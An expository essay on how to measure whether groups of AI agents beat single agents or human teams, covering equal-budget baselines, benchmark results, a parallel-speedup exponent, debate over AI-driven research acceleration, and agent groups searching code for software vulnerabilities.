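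Lorge and Solomon's second model divides a problem into stages, and the group passes a stage if any member does. In this model, communication can achieve something that extra attempts can't. Suppose a task has four stages and an agent passes each with probability 0.1. One agent finishes the task once in 10,000 attempts, and at least one of ten separate agents succeeds about once in 1,000. If the ten share their results after each stage, they pass each stage 65% of the time and all four 18% of the time. This assumes that the agents can tell when a stage is complete, since otherwise they may build on a mistake.

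### Gains and losses from coordination

Coordination gain is the group's score minus the independent-attempts baseline when both use the same total budget. In the four-stage example, it is about 18 points.

Two systems seldom use exactly the same amount of every resource, so *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proposes a rule for unequal budgets. If separate attempts use no more resources than the group and do at least as well, the group has no gain. To show a gain, the group must beat separate attempts that used at least as many resources. This shows a gain only over the baseline tested, because agents that don't communicate can use the same budget to make more attempts, think longer on each one, or do some of both, and a better mix might have beaten the group.

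The gain from coordination can be negative. Choi and colleagues (2025) tested debate, in which agents read each other's answers and may revise their own, on 14 combinations of model and benchmark. According to the reanalysis by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, a single agent averaged 67.0%, a vote among five agents 74.7%, and a debate among five 71.5%. The vote used the answers the five agents gave before debating, so the discussion used extra computing and lowered the score by about three points, even though debate still beat a single agent by 4.5 points.

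A simple model shows how this happens. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. If a share p of the agents is right, that share changes by

(1 − p)a − pb

which is negative whenever p is above a/(a + b). If a and b are both 0.2, one round lifts a group that is 30% right to 38% and lowers a group that is 70% right to 62%. The model leaves out the pull of large majorities, since a and b stay the same however many agents agree. But it explains why the same discussion can help weak agents and harm strong ones.

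The controlled study by Kim, Gu and colleagues fits this pattern. Its journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), covers 260 configurations. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds*, which covers an earlier version with 180 experiments, reports that adding agents brought little or made things worse once a single agent solved more than about 45% of tasks. At that level, separate attempts also leave less room for improvement, because five attempts with a 45% chance of success each on every task, plus a perfect checker, already succeed 95% of the time.

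### When every agent has the same information

In many tests, all the agents read the same question and nobody knows anything the others don't. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking Token Budgets*, argue that a group has no advantage in principle here. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that agents in a group write from C. Then

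I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Summarising a text can lose information about the answer but can't create any, so a perfect reader of C does at least as well as a perfect reader of M. Their experiments used questions whose answers require several linked facts, and single agents matched or beat groups when both could spend the same number of tokens on reasoning.

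Groups may have an advantage because language models sometimes overlook facts in the middle of a long text. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that when the researchers deliberately corrupted the text, structured teams did better than the single agent at high levels of corruption. Teams also helped more when the underlying model was weaker. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) adds that one agent can't make good use of a whole group's tokens if its model handles long texts poorly. This is a reason to divide the reading among several agents, but they might gain most of the benefit without discussing anything.

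Teams and single agents have also tied on equal budgets outside question-answering. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared a team with a single agent on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. With the same number of model calls, the team scored 1.5 percentage points higher, a difference of two tasks out of 134 and well within chance. When the team was allowed two to three times as much computing, both scored 73.9%.

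Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also audited nine published studies to see how much the choice of baseline matters. Some comparisons tested a group against both a single agent answering once and several separate attempts. The group beat the single answer in 123 of these, but in 53 of the 123 (43%), its lead disappeared or reversed against separate attempts, which are the fair baseline. The audit is by one researcher and covers few studies.

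### When each agent has part of the information

Communication matters most when agents start with different facts. Psychologists test this with "hidden profile" problems, in which the facts everyone has point to the wrong choice, but each person also has a private fact that points to the right one. Groups of people often discuss what they all already know and never share the private facts.

Anthropic gave such problems to groups of four agents, which discussed and then voted on two options in scenarios such as hiring someone or buying a house. Most of the agents voted for the right option in about 85% of 400 episodes when the groups ran Claude Mythos 5, and in 17–36% when they ran other models. Four agents voting by coin toss would reach a majority for the right option 31% of the time, so most of the models did about as well as chance or worse. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly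 nearly 100% of the time.

That comparison shows how much the groups lost by having to communicate, but it isn't the independent-attempts baseline. Agents that never talked would see mostly misleading evidence and might score close to zero, so even a poor group could have a positive coordination gain while doing much worse than one well-informed agent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a similar experiment with four options and another control, in which agents received messages that didn't match the problem. Agents that debated with divided evidence beat separate agents that had used a smaller budget, but they did worse than both the agents with irrelevant messages and random guessing. Their lead over the separate agents is therefore poor evidence that they had shared the right facts.

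TeamBench applies the same idea to software and data work by dividing the job among three roles. A planner reads the full requirements but can't touch the files. An executor edits the files but sees only a short brief, and a verifier decides whether the result is acceptable. The operating system enforces these limits, so an agent can't do another's job. On 155 tasks with the same model in every role, the teams scored 0.5 points more on average than a single agent with full access. Kim, Kim and colleagues could not distinguish this difference from chance.

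The average combines very different results across tasks. Teams scored 15.7 points more than the single agent on the fifth of tasks where the single agent did worst, and 7 to 10 points less on the three-fifths where it did best. Some of this may be luck, because a task where the single agent has an unlucky run counts as one where it does badly, and a second attempt by anyone would tend to go better. But Kim, Kim and colleagues also found that only about a fifth of the key details in the planner's messages reappeared in the executor's work, which could lower a team's score. This measure undercounts what the executor understood, since it could use a detail without repeating the words, but it suggests that a lot of information was lost between them.

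TeamBench also shows how a scoring rule can create a false coordination gain. *Global Coherence* (2026) reanalysed released runs from six models on 28 tasks. Under the default grader, teams had a pass rate of 35.4% and single agents 15.9%. But the grader also required a sign-off file, which single agents often forgot to write; in a team, the verifier writes it. The benchmark's own leaderboard counts runs that failed only for that reason as passes. Scored that way, the pass rates are 36.0% for teams and 31.1% for single agents, and the difference is no longer statistically significant.

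Kim, Kim and colleagues put people under the same restrictions in 40 sessions. People working alone went straight through the task. Human teams spent more effort finding out what the others knew, and people paired with AI agents often approved the result quickly. So a human team, like an AI team, can be a weak reference if the test withholds facts from its members. If a test divides the information, its designers should compare groups with groups and say whether the division reflects a real obstacle, such as confidentiality, or exists only for the test.

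### When agents can check their progress

The best evidence for coordination comes from long tasks where agents can tell whether they are making progress. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley released on 17 September, tested groups of agents on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. Each game has six to ten levels and no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model that rarely finishes a game, which left room for improvement, whereas stronger models now succeed easily.

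Park and colleagues ran 64 solo trials and 20 trials with groups of five on each of 25 games. Each agent had the same number of actions per level, whether it played alone or in a group. The groups had no manager or fixed roles. Their members recorded findings, failures and scores in a shared log, and were told to start with different approaches and adopt a teammate's only if it had clearly done better. The groups solved 8.0% and five separate agents solved 2.2%, a coordination gain of 5.8 percentage points.

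The groups had the same number of actions as the separate agents but used nearly twice as many output tokens. One can allow for the extra tokens by giving the baseline ten separate agents. The solo results imply that ten would have solved about 3.9%, so the groups would still lead by roughly four percentage points.

Nearly all of the evidence comes from four games, because the groups never finished the other 21. On the game LP85, no solo agent succeeded in 64 trials, while groups succeeded in 13 of 20. A solo agent might still win occasionally, since one with a true success rate of 4.6% would fail all 64 trials one time in twenty. But even at that rate, the chance that at least one of five separate agents would succeed is only 21%, far below the groups' 65%.

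Park and colleagues calculate that matching a group of five takes 33 separate agents. This estimate is less secure because it depends on two games that a solo agent won only once in 64 trials. With one more solo win in each, about 21 agents would have been enough. The estimate is also an average over games, and on one of them, LP85, no number of agents drawn from the 64 solo trials would match the groups.

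The researchers also varied the action budget on two games where groups had done well. A single agent with five times the usual budget never finished SB26, and its success rate on LP85 peaked at 10%. Groups of five did better, but five agents sharing one agent's normal budget did worse than one agent using all of it. With the same model and games, coordination therefore hurt performance on a small budget and helped on a larger one.

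The group's records from another task show the stages in Lorge and Solomon's second model. The agents had to write a program that packs irregular shapes made of squares into the smallest possible rectangle. One agent proposed placing each piece where it touches the most other pieces, but its version was slow. A second agent rebuilt the method from the first agent's message, without reading its code, and made a more thorough search fast enough to use. A third then also counted contact with the rectangle's walls. The resulting program left 5.5% of the rectangle empty on average, compared with 11.7% for the best program by a solo agent. Park and colleagues ran 20 groups of three agents and 60 solo agents for three hours each, so the two sides had equal agent-hours. However, these figures compare only the best run on each side.

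Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, found similar gains on a wider range of work, including formal proofs, hydrology and fast code for graphics chips. Each agent worked for 12 hours, and an automatic scorer rated every attempt. The best of ten 10-agent teams beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks. When the task was to turn a mathematical proof into a form a computer can check, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best separate agent scored 19.0.

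Their explanation uses the average and the spread of scores. If scores follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N attempts is about

μ + σ√(2 ln N)

which rises very slowly with N. The best of 100 attempts is typically only about one standard deviation above the best of ten. Anything that raises the average attempt by more than that is worth a tenfold cut in the number of attempts. On one machine-learning task, a team of ten averaged 79.0 points and a separate agent 52.1, a difference of 2.3 standard deviations.

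Wang and colleagues also tried teams of 100 on four tasks, and on all four they scored below the best of ten small teams. On two tasks they scored below the best of 100 separate agents, which is a negative coordination gain. The agents tended to copy the leading solution. In one small team, six of eight teammates resubmitted a peer's new best result within ten minutes. Copying spreads a good idea quickly, but agents that copy stop looking for a better one. The largest teams had only a few runs each, and their forum index showed only new and unread posts, so a better forum might have helped. Teams with a manager did worse on the three tasks where this was tried, because workers had to wait for instructions and could share findings only through the manager.

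*Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) reports a smaller advantage for a team of agents on a route-planning task where each agent handles part of the plan. The team met the quality threshold in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 32 for a single agent and 31 for the best of three separate attempts. The team cost $0.23 a run, and the single agent cost $0.16.

### Why the results disagree

| Study | Task | Held equal | Score visible during the work? | Group compared with agents that don't communicate |
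|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debates reanalysed by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi | questions with fixed answers | group used more | no | about 3 points worse |
| Tran and Kiela | questions needing several facts | reasoning tokens | no | equal or worse |
| Park and colleagues | puzzle games | actions | yes | 8.0% against 2.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | long optimisation tasks | agent-hours | yes | better on 10 of 12 tasks |

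In the studies in the first two rows, agents answered questions that can be answered in one go, and they had no score for comparing their answers. A persuasive wrong answer could therefore spread as easily as a right one. In the studies in the other two rows, agents could measure a teammate's discovery before adopting it. Park and colleagues tested this explanation only lightly, but their result on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, is consistent with it. Groups of two agents did no better there than two separate attempts, and the agents may have had no reliable way to rank partial solutions.

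"Equal budget" can also mean two things. A researcher can divide one agent's budget among the members of a group, or give every member a full budget and allow the other side the same total. Both comparisons are fair, but the first leaves each agent with little of its budget after reading its messages. Park and colleagues' results changed from positive to negative when they switched from the second method to the first.

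The structure of the task also matters. In the planning game where the groups tested by Kim, Gu and colleagues did badly, every action changes what is possible next. The ARC-AGI-3 games are sequential too, but each agent played its own copy, so it could use a teammate's discovery without the teammate's moves affecting its game.

### Large groups without a baseline

Some of the largest experiments can't show a coordination gain because they didn't test the same number of agents working separately. In *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), groups of agents had six hours to rebuild complex programs from scratch. On five of the hardest tasks in the benchmark, the share of tests passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 28.8% with 128. The best of 128 separate attempts, chosen by a grader, would also have scored higher than a single attempt, though agents working separately might have struggled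 to finish programs with hundreds of thousands of lines. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) likewise found that teams beat a solo agent on the same benchmark, but the teams used much more computing power.

Anthropic's game-building experiment measured how agents coordinate, but produced no score to compare with separate work. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to make a text-based fantasy game. They proposed changes to a shared body of code, and someone then had to merge each change. Larger groups merged a smaller share of their changes, and the drop was steepest for two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, each of these models proposed around 900 changes and left most unmerged, often because they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents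 both worked on the same files and merged reliably. All the games were bad, whether the agents had free choice, assigned roles or a chief executive.

Putting even millions of agents together doesn't ensure that they coordinate. MoltBook, a social platform for AI agents, has more than two million of them. When researchers placed test agents there, the population did no better than individual leading models on hard reasoning problems and often failed at trivial joint tasks. Discussions rarely went past a single reply, so the agents hardly ever built on each other's work.

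OpenAI's best-known group result has no baseline either. In September 2026 the company announced that 10,000 agents had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent AI at OpenAI, gave most of the credit to the underlying model and said he "wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent". He had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents and thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not tested this because running thousands of agents is so expensive.

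## Time, computing and money: what each side may spend

A claim that a group of agents beat a human team is incomplete without the time, computing and money each side used. A tester can give two AI systems the same number of tokens, but people don't use tokens, and they need wages and sleep, which agents don't. Comparing agents with people therefore requires a unit that applies to both, and which side wins can depend on the unit chosen.

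### Four ways to match the budgets

A tester can match human and AI teams on elapsed time, total working hours, money or number of workers. Suppose a publisher compares how many mistakes each team finds in an enormous encyclopedia. Each hour, a fact-checker finds four mistakes and earns $50, while an agent finds one and uses $20 of computing. The publisher employs five fact-checkers, who each work 40 hours a week, and can run up to 100 agents around the clock.

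| What the tester holds equal | Mistakes found by the five people | Mistakes found by agents | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time: one week | 800 | 16,800 (100 agents) | agents |
| Working hours: 200 | 800 | 200 | people |
| Money: $10,000 | 800 | 500 | people |
| Number of workers: five, for one week | 800 | 840 | agents |

The agents win the first comparison by a factor of 21, but their week costs $336,000, compared with $10,000 for the people. They win the last one only because they work through the night. The people find more mistakes per hour and per dollar. If the price of computing halved, $10,000 would pay for 1,000 agent-hours, and the agents would also win the comparison based on money without getting better at finding mistakes. A comparison based on money therefore needs to give the date of the prices it uses.

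Elapsed time is the natural choice for anyone with a deadline, such as a newspaper on election night, and money for a buyer who can wait. The bill should include the wages of anyone who directs the agents or checks their work. Fixed costs should count the same way for both sides, so a tester who leaves out the cost of training the model should also leave out the cost of educating the fact-checkers.

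When both sides get the same working hours, the result depends on hardware as well as skill. The same model on faster chips reads and writes more in an hour, so its hourly score rises although its skill hasn't changed. Limiting tokens or actions instead avoids this problem when both sides are AI systems, but it doesn't give a matching limit for humans, because tokens can't be converted into human hours.

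The number of workers is the least useful of the four because nobody can say for certain what counts as one agent. For example, the "ultra" setting for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models coordinates several agents in parallel to finish complex tasks faster. The customer sends one request and gets one answer, so ultra could count as one worker or as many. The publisher in the example could also replace ten agents working for one hour with one agent working for ten hours, at about the same cost.

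### When the winner depends on the time allowed

The size of the budget matters as well as the unit. In 2024 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared agents with human experts on RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks such as making a piece of code run faster. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The two-hour result alone would have suggested that the agents were superhuman at AI research.

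Those models are long out of date, and newer ones would hold their lead for longer. The 32 hours were a total across separate attempts. On the human side, this meant several experts working eight hours each, with only the best attempt counting. One expert working for 32 hours might have done better by building on the first day's work, or worse by staying with a bad idea.

Time limits can also change how two AI models compare. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, on two security benchmarks. Opus 5 did well with a two-hour budget but fell behind Mythos 5 at six hours.

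Evaluators should measure both sides at several budgets. If the agents do better with up to five hours and the people do better with more time, the agents should be called "superhuman within five hours" rather than simply "superhuman".

### How much faster a bigger group finishes

Adding workers usually gets a job done sooner but takes more work in total, because people repeat each other's efforts and spend time on coordination. Economists describe the trade-off with one number, λ (lambda), which this comparison can borrow as a *parallel exponent*. If one worker needs time T₁ to reach a result, n workers need

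Tₙ = T₁ / n^λ

At λ = 1, ten workers finish in a tenth of the time. At λ = 0, the nine extra workers make no difference. The total work is the number of workers multiplied by the time they take:

n × Tₙ = T₁ × n^(1 − λ)

| Number of agents | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 times faster, 3.2 times the work | 5 times faster, 2 times the work | 10 times faster, same work |
| 100 | 10 times faster, 10 times the work | 25 times faster, 4 times the work | 100 times faster, same work |
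| 10,000 | 100 times faster, 100 times the work | 631 times faster, 16 times the work | 10,000 times faster, same work |

If every agent costs the same per hour, the total cost is proportional to the number of agent-hours. At λ = 0.5, a hundred agents would finish a 100-hour, $2,000 job in 10 hours, but the cost would rise to $20,000.

The economist Charles Jones used the same exponent, λ, in a 1995 model of research and growth to account for scientists duplicating each other's discoveries. Economists call it the "stepping on toes" parameter. According to Understanding AI, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimated in 2026 that groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents have a λ between 0.5 and 0.7, which he considered close to economists' estimates for human teams.

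If he is right, the agents' advantage over people comes mostly from their numbers. When λ is the same on both sides, doubling both the agents and the people leaves the comparison unchanged. But a company can start a thousand more agents in an afternoon, while hiring a thousand more mathematicians would take years. The encyclopedia example assumed λ = 1, which is reasonable because each worker can take a different volume. On a job where λ was 0.5 for both sides, 100 agents would beat the five people by a factor of about 5 in the same week, instead of 21.

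To measure λ, a researcher can time groups of different sizes until they reach the same score. If one agent takes 20 hours and ten agents take 5, the group is four times as fast, and

λ = ln 4 / ln 10 ≈ 0.6

The answer depends on the task and the target score, so an estimate from one kind of work may not apply to another. The exponent can also change with the size of the group. For example, ten agents may be able to divide a program into ten sensible parts, but the next ninety might then have to edit files that other agents are already editing.

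A high λ also doesn't prove that the agents are cooperating. Suppose a problem needs one lucky idea, and an agent has the same small chance of finding it in every hour of work. A hundred agents that never communicate will then find it a hundred times sooner, on average, than one agent, so λ = 1 even though the coordination gain is zero.

The formula also assumes that one worker would finish eventually. No solo agent won the puzzle game LP85 in 64 trials, so there is no solo time to put into the formula. A group that wins such a game may be doing something that a single agent can't do at any speed, and λ can't describe that.

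### Anthropic's tests with 1 to 100 agents

Anthropic tested how group size affects the performance of Claude Opus 5.5 agents, using the model it released in September 2026. Most of the gain came from going from one agent to ten, according to Understanding AI, which cites the system card (the document of test results that comes with a model). After two hours, 100 agents were far ahead of groups of 10 and 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

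This is roughly what a constant λ between 0.5 and 0.7 would produce. Ten agents would need between 6 and 10 hours to match what 100 had done in two, and thirty agents would need 4 or 5. The 100 agents would have used 200 agent-hours, compared with between 63 and 100 for the ten. Ten agents are therefore better value for a customer who can wait until the evening, but one who needs the result by lunchtime should choose 100.

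But small groups can also catch up because a test has become too easy. If 100 agents reach the highest score that the test allows, or that the model can manage, their score stops rising while the smaller groups' scores approach it. A harder test might show that the larger group can do things the smaller ones can't.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, also includes tests of groups on BrowseComp and on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark. Six days after publishing the card, Anthropic corrected its section on the groups' harnesses, replacing "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget". A score achieved with a million-token cap means something quite different from one achieved with no cap, and readers could not have told from the scores alone whether there was a cap.

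### Whether more agents can solve harder problems

A group that finishes sooner can't necessarily solve harder problems. In a 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, the futurist Ramez Naam argues that the gain in speed is real but the gain in ability to solve harder problems is small. OpenAI, for example, ran 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, or about a century of agent time. In his view, the number of agents shows only how many AI researchers were running, not what the additional ones contributed.

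Naam sorts returns by how fast they shrink. With power-law returns, output grows as the input raised to some exponent. Doubling the output takes 4 times the input if the exponent is 0.5, 32 times if it is 0.2, and 1,024 times if it is 0.1. With logarithmic returns, which shrink faster, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same number of points, so going from 100 agents to 1,000 helps no more than going from 10 to 100 but costs ten times as much. With returns below logarithmic, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, and the score may stop rising. Naam finds that the clearest evidence on larger teams shows logarithmic returns or worse when the measure is solving harder problems, though he admits that the experiments are few and imperfect.

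One of his figures comes from OpenAI, which used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If experiments grow as a power of token use, the exponent is about 0.1. However, tokens are a poor stand-in for agents working on experiments. Much of the extra use may have gone into writing code or reading papers, and experiments also need chips, which using more tokens doesn't provide. The figure is better evidence that AI activity is a bad measure of AI output than evidence about how groups of agents perform.

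The experiments with larger teams partly support Naam. Wang and colleagues' teams of 100 did worse than the best of ten small teams. But Park and colleagues' groups of five often won LP85, while a single agent with the same total number of actions rarely did, so going from one agent to five increased what the agents could solve. Both results are compatible with Anthropic's finding that the first few agents matter most.

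Agents with large budgets can also fail to produce publishable research. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days, thousands of dollars of computing and the central questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the agents' versions 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Kirgis and colleagues blamed, among other things, poor judgement of what is worth publishing, failure to back out of dead ends, and weak awareness of the resources available. More agents with the same faults could have run more experiments without asking better questions. However, the experiment covered only two papers, and the graders were judging rival attempts at their own work.

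### When speed becomes ability

The simplest reply to Naam is that most work has a deadline. Suppose a job takes one agent 40 hours and the result is worthless after five hours. From the customer's point of view, a single agent can't do this job, however good its work is. A group can if it is eight times as fast as one agent, which takes 64 agents at λ = 0.5 and about 20 at λ = 0.7.

The same reasoning gives the right size for a group when delay is expensive but not fatal. If each hour of delay costs D and each agent-hour costs c, the total cost is lowest with

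n = (λ / (1 − λ)) × (D / c)

agents. When a power cut costs a factory $1,000 an hour and an agent costs $20, the factory should use 50 agents to look for the fault if λ = 0.5, and about 117 if λ = 0.7. If a delay costs only $20 an hour, one or two agents are enough. The number of agents that it makes sense to use therefore says as much about the urgency of the job as about the agents.

Some problems are beyond the agents whatever the deadline. If a proof needs an idea that the model can't produce, a thousand copies will fail however long they have. Naam's point still holds for such problems, and a tester can often identify them by giving a small group much more time and checking whether it catches up.

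Research on AI itself could be an exception. Understanding AI points out that agents running experiments on how to improve AI make the next model smarter, not themselves. Faster research produces that model sooner, and it may then solve problems that no number of the old agents could. A test of the present group wouldn't detect this ability, because only the next model would have it.

How far this process could go depends partly on λ. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, L the number of AI researchers at work, and β a number that says how quickly further improvements get harder to find. In growth models like Jones's, A grows at the rate

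g = k × L^λ / A^β

where k is a constant. Now suppose that each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Both L and A double, so the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last one. Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. With an invented β of 0.6, each doubling would take 7% less time than the one before at λ = 0.7, and 7% more at λ = 0.5. Ord's range could therefore mean either acceleration or slowdown.

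Naam objects that well-known models of this process start from much more generous assumptions. In Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's illustrative model, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers (λ = 1). Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast (λ ≈ 1.4). In Ord's range, a doubling would make research only 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. If returns are logarithmic, as Naam suspects they are for hard problems, going from one million agents to two million would speed up research by just 5%. He tentatively estimates that the feedback from better software to faster research is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself.

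Ord reaches a similar conclusion. In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he said that self-improving AI probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion, a runaway rise in AI ability. Noam Brown of OpenAI doesn't expect groups of agents to make AI research a hundred times faster any time soon, according to Understanding AI, but he hasn't ruled out a threefold speedup. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI and later led safety at the US government's main AI agency, is far more worried. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he expects much faster gains in ability within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research.

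Much of this disagreement is about what kind of work AI research involves. Groups do best on long tasks where agents can check their progress, and much AI research consists of changing a training method and measuring whether the score goes up. On that work, λ could be higher than Ord's estimate. Naam thinks that self-sustaining progress will also need conceptual breakthroughs, and agents can't easily measure whether they are halfway to one. λ may differ between the two kinds of work, so Ord's estimate doesn't settle the disagreement. Even a high λ on experiments would help only until there were no more chips to run them on.

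### A contest that limited the hours but not the computing

The 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), held in Baku that September, show what a fixed time limit can and can't establish. Each of the 139 university teams had three students, one computer and five hours to solve 12 problems. A program counts as correct only if it passes all of the judges' secret tests, so there is little room to dispute which problems a team solved.

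OpenAI entered a system in a separate AI track, with the same problems and five-hour limit as the student teams. It solved all 12 problems, and the best human team, from St Petersburg State University, solved 11. A system from Google DeepMind solved 10, which would have placed it second among the student teams.

The human reference is stronger than a single team. No other team solved the one problem that the St Petersburg students missed, so the pooled score of all 139 teams was 11. OpenAI's system beat the whole field, which had put in about 2,000 person-hours, but only by one problem, and one contest is a small sample. The people who set the problem that every team missed could solve it, and many of the students probably could too with another day.

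The rules fixed the elapsed time for both sides, and the number of workers and computers for the human side. They didn't limit the AI side's computing, and OpenAI didn't publish how much it used. Three students working for five hours put in 15 hours of work, which would cost $1,500 at a professional rate of $100 an hour. If the system's computing cost less than that, the system beat the best team on money as well as time. If it cost $150,000, a sponsor could have hired a hundred such teams for the same money, though none of the 139 teams at the contest solved the last problem.

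We also can't learn much about coordination from the result. OpenAI said that GPT-5 and an experimental model both produced solutions, and that the experimental model chose which to submit. This is more like separate attempts with a checker than a team. Google DeepMind described a system closer to a coordinated group, in which several agents proposed solutions, ran tests and revised their work based on all the attempts. That system solved fewer problems, but the two systems used different models and their budgets are unknown, so we can't tell from the contest which arrangement was better.

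thezvi's *AI #189* reports that OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open mathematics problems in October 2026, and that it gave the average computing used as three hours of "Pro-level compute" per question. If that average covers all 500 problems, solved or not, OpenAI used nearly 17 hours per problem solved. Other AI companies can use a figure like this to compare their systems with OpenAI's. Comparing the system with mathematicians would also require the price of an hour of this computing and an estimate of how many hours people had already spent on the same problems.

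## Groups of agents looking for software vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do something its owner didn't mean to allow, such as read another customer's records or take control of the computer. Most bugs aren't vulnerabilities. A misspelled menu, for example, doesn't help an attacker. Security researchers look for vulnerabilities by reading code, feeding programs strange inputs and checking whether anything suspicious they find could cause harm.

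The search for vulnerabilities divides well among agents because they can read different files of a program at the same time. The kernel (the core) of the Linux operating system has more than 40 million lines of code, far more than one person could read. As Anthropic points out, an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil another agent's search. But some flaws arise only when two distant parts of a program interact, and an agent that sees only one part may find nothing wrong with it.

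Reading the same code repeatedly also helps. Beebom's *OpenAI’s o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel* describes a 2025 test in which the researcher Sean Heelan ran several models 100 times each on Linux code with a flaw he already knew about. OpenAI's o3 found it in 8 runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none. At 8% per run, 28 separate runs have a 90% chance of finding the flaw at least once, without any coordination. Heelan could check the reports against the flaw he knew, but someone looking for unknown flaws would have to investigate every report, including the false alarms.

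### A test with no top score

Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities a large program contains, so a group of agents that finds 200 may have found nearly all of them or one in a hundred. A mathematics benchmark, by contrast, has a fixed number of problems, so a score of 60% has a clear meaning.

Vulnerability counts also rise when people look harder. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* (2026) reports that the number of catalogued vulnerabilities fixed in each Linux release rose from roughly 500 to more than 1,500 as AI tools went through the code. The tools were searching obscure sections that people rarely revisit, including drivers for hardware that hardly anyone still uses, so the increase doesn't mean the kernel had become three times as dangerous. A group that searches neglected code can therefore find many vulnerabilities without being better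 at finding them than people who concentrate on the important parts.

### Anthropic's experiment with 45 agents

In Anthropic's forum experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects together and could choose where to look. Anthropic compared them with separate agents that had no forum. It told each of the separate agents to search a specific section of the projects' core directories, which hold the main code. All the agents ran on Claude Mythos Preview.

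| | Coordinated group | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per find | about 102,000 | about 310,000 |
| Finds in the core directories | about 133 | 21 |
| All tokens divided by core finds | about 203,000 | about 310,000 |

The group found nearly 13 times as many vulnerabilities but used about four times as many tokens. It found them at a roughly constant rate, so after 6.5 million tokens it would have had about 64, three times the separate agents' total. About half of those would have been outside the core directories, where the separate agents weren't supposed to look. That leaves about 32 finds in the core directories against 21, and with numbers this small the difference could be luck. Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable in tokens per find within the core directories. The group may have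 been somewhat more efficient there than the figure in the table's last row, which counts all its tokens, including those it used elsewhere.

Freedom to search anywhere clearly helped the group, but Anthropic could have given the separate agents the same freedom, without any coordination, by changing their instructions. An independent-attempts baseline would use 45 agents with the group's instructions and 27 million tokens but no forum, and count each flaw once even if several agents found it. Those agents might have duplicated a lot of work, since copies of a model tend to make similar choices. Preventing this duplication could be the forum's main benefit. The agents in the group also built tools and specialised in particular types of flaw. Anthropic predicts that such groups will come to dominate uncoordinated search, but this experiment doesn't separate the effect of the forum from the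 effect of being free to search anywhere.

The choice of model mattered a great deal. A coordinated group running on Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 vulnerabilities, less than a sixth of the Mythos Preview group's total, though the two groups may not have used the same number of tokens.

The separate agents found 21 vulnerabilities. The group found 12 of these, or 57%, and missed nine. Anthropic calls the methods "largely complementary" because so few vulnerabilities appeared on both lists, but the overlap couldn't have been more than 21.

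### Estimating how many flaws remain

Biologists use overlaps like this to count fish. Suppose they catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. They later catch 50 fish and see marks on 10. Since a fifth of the second catch has marks, the 100 marked fish are probably about a fifth of the population, so the lake holds about 500. This method is called capture–recapture. If the two catches contain n₁ and n₂ fish, and m fish appear in both, the estimated total is

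N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

The same formula gives a rough total for the core directories in Anthropic's experiment. The group found about 133 flaws there, the separate agents found 21, and 12 were on both lists, so

N ≈ 133 × 21 / 12 ≈ 230

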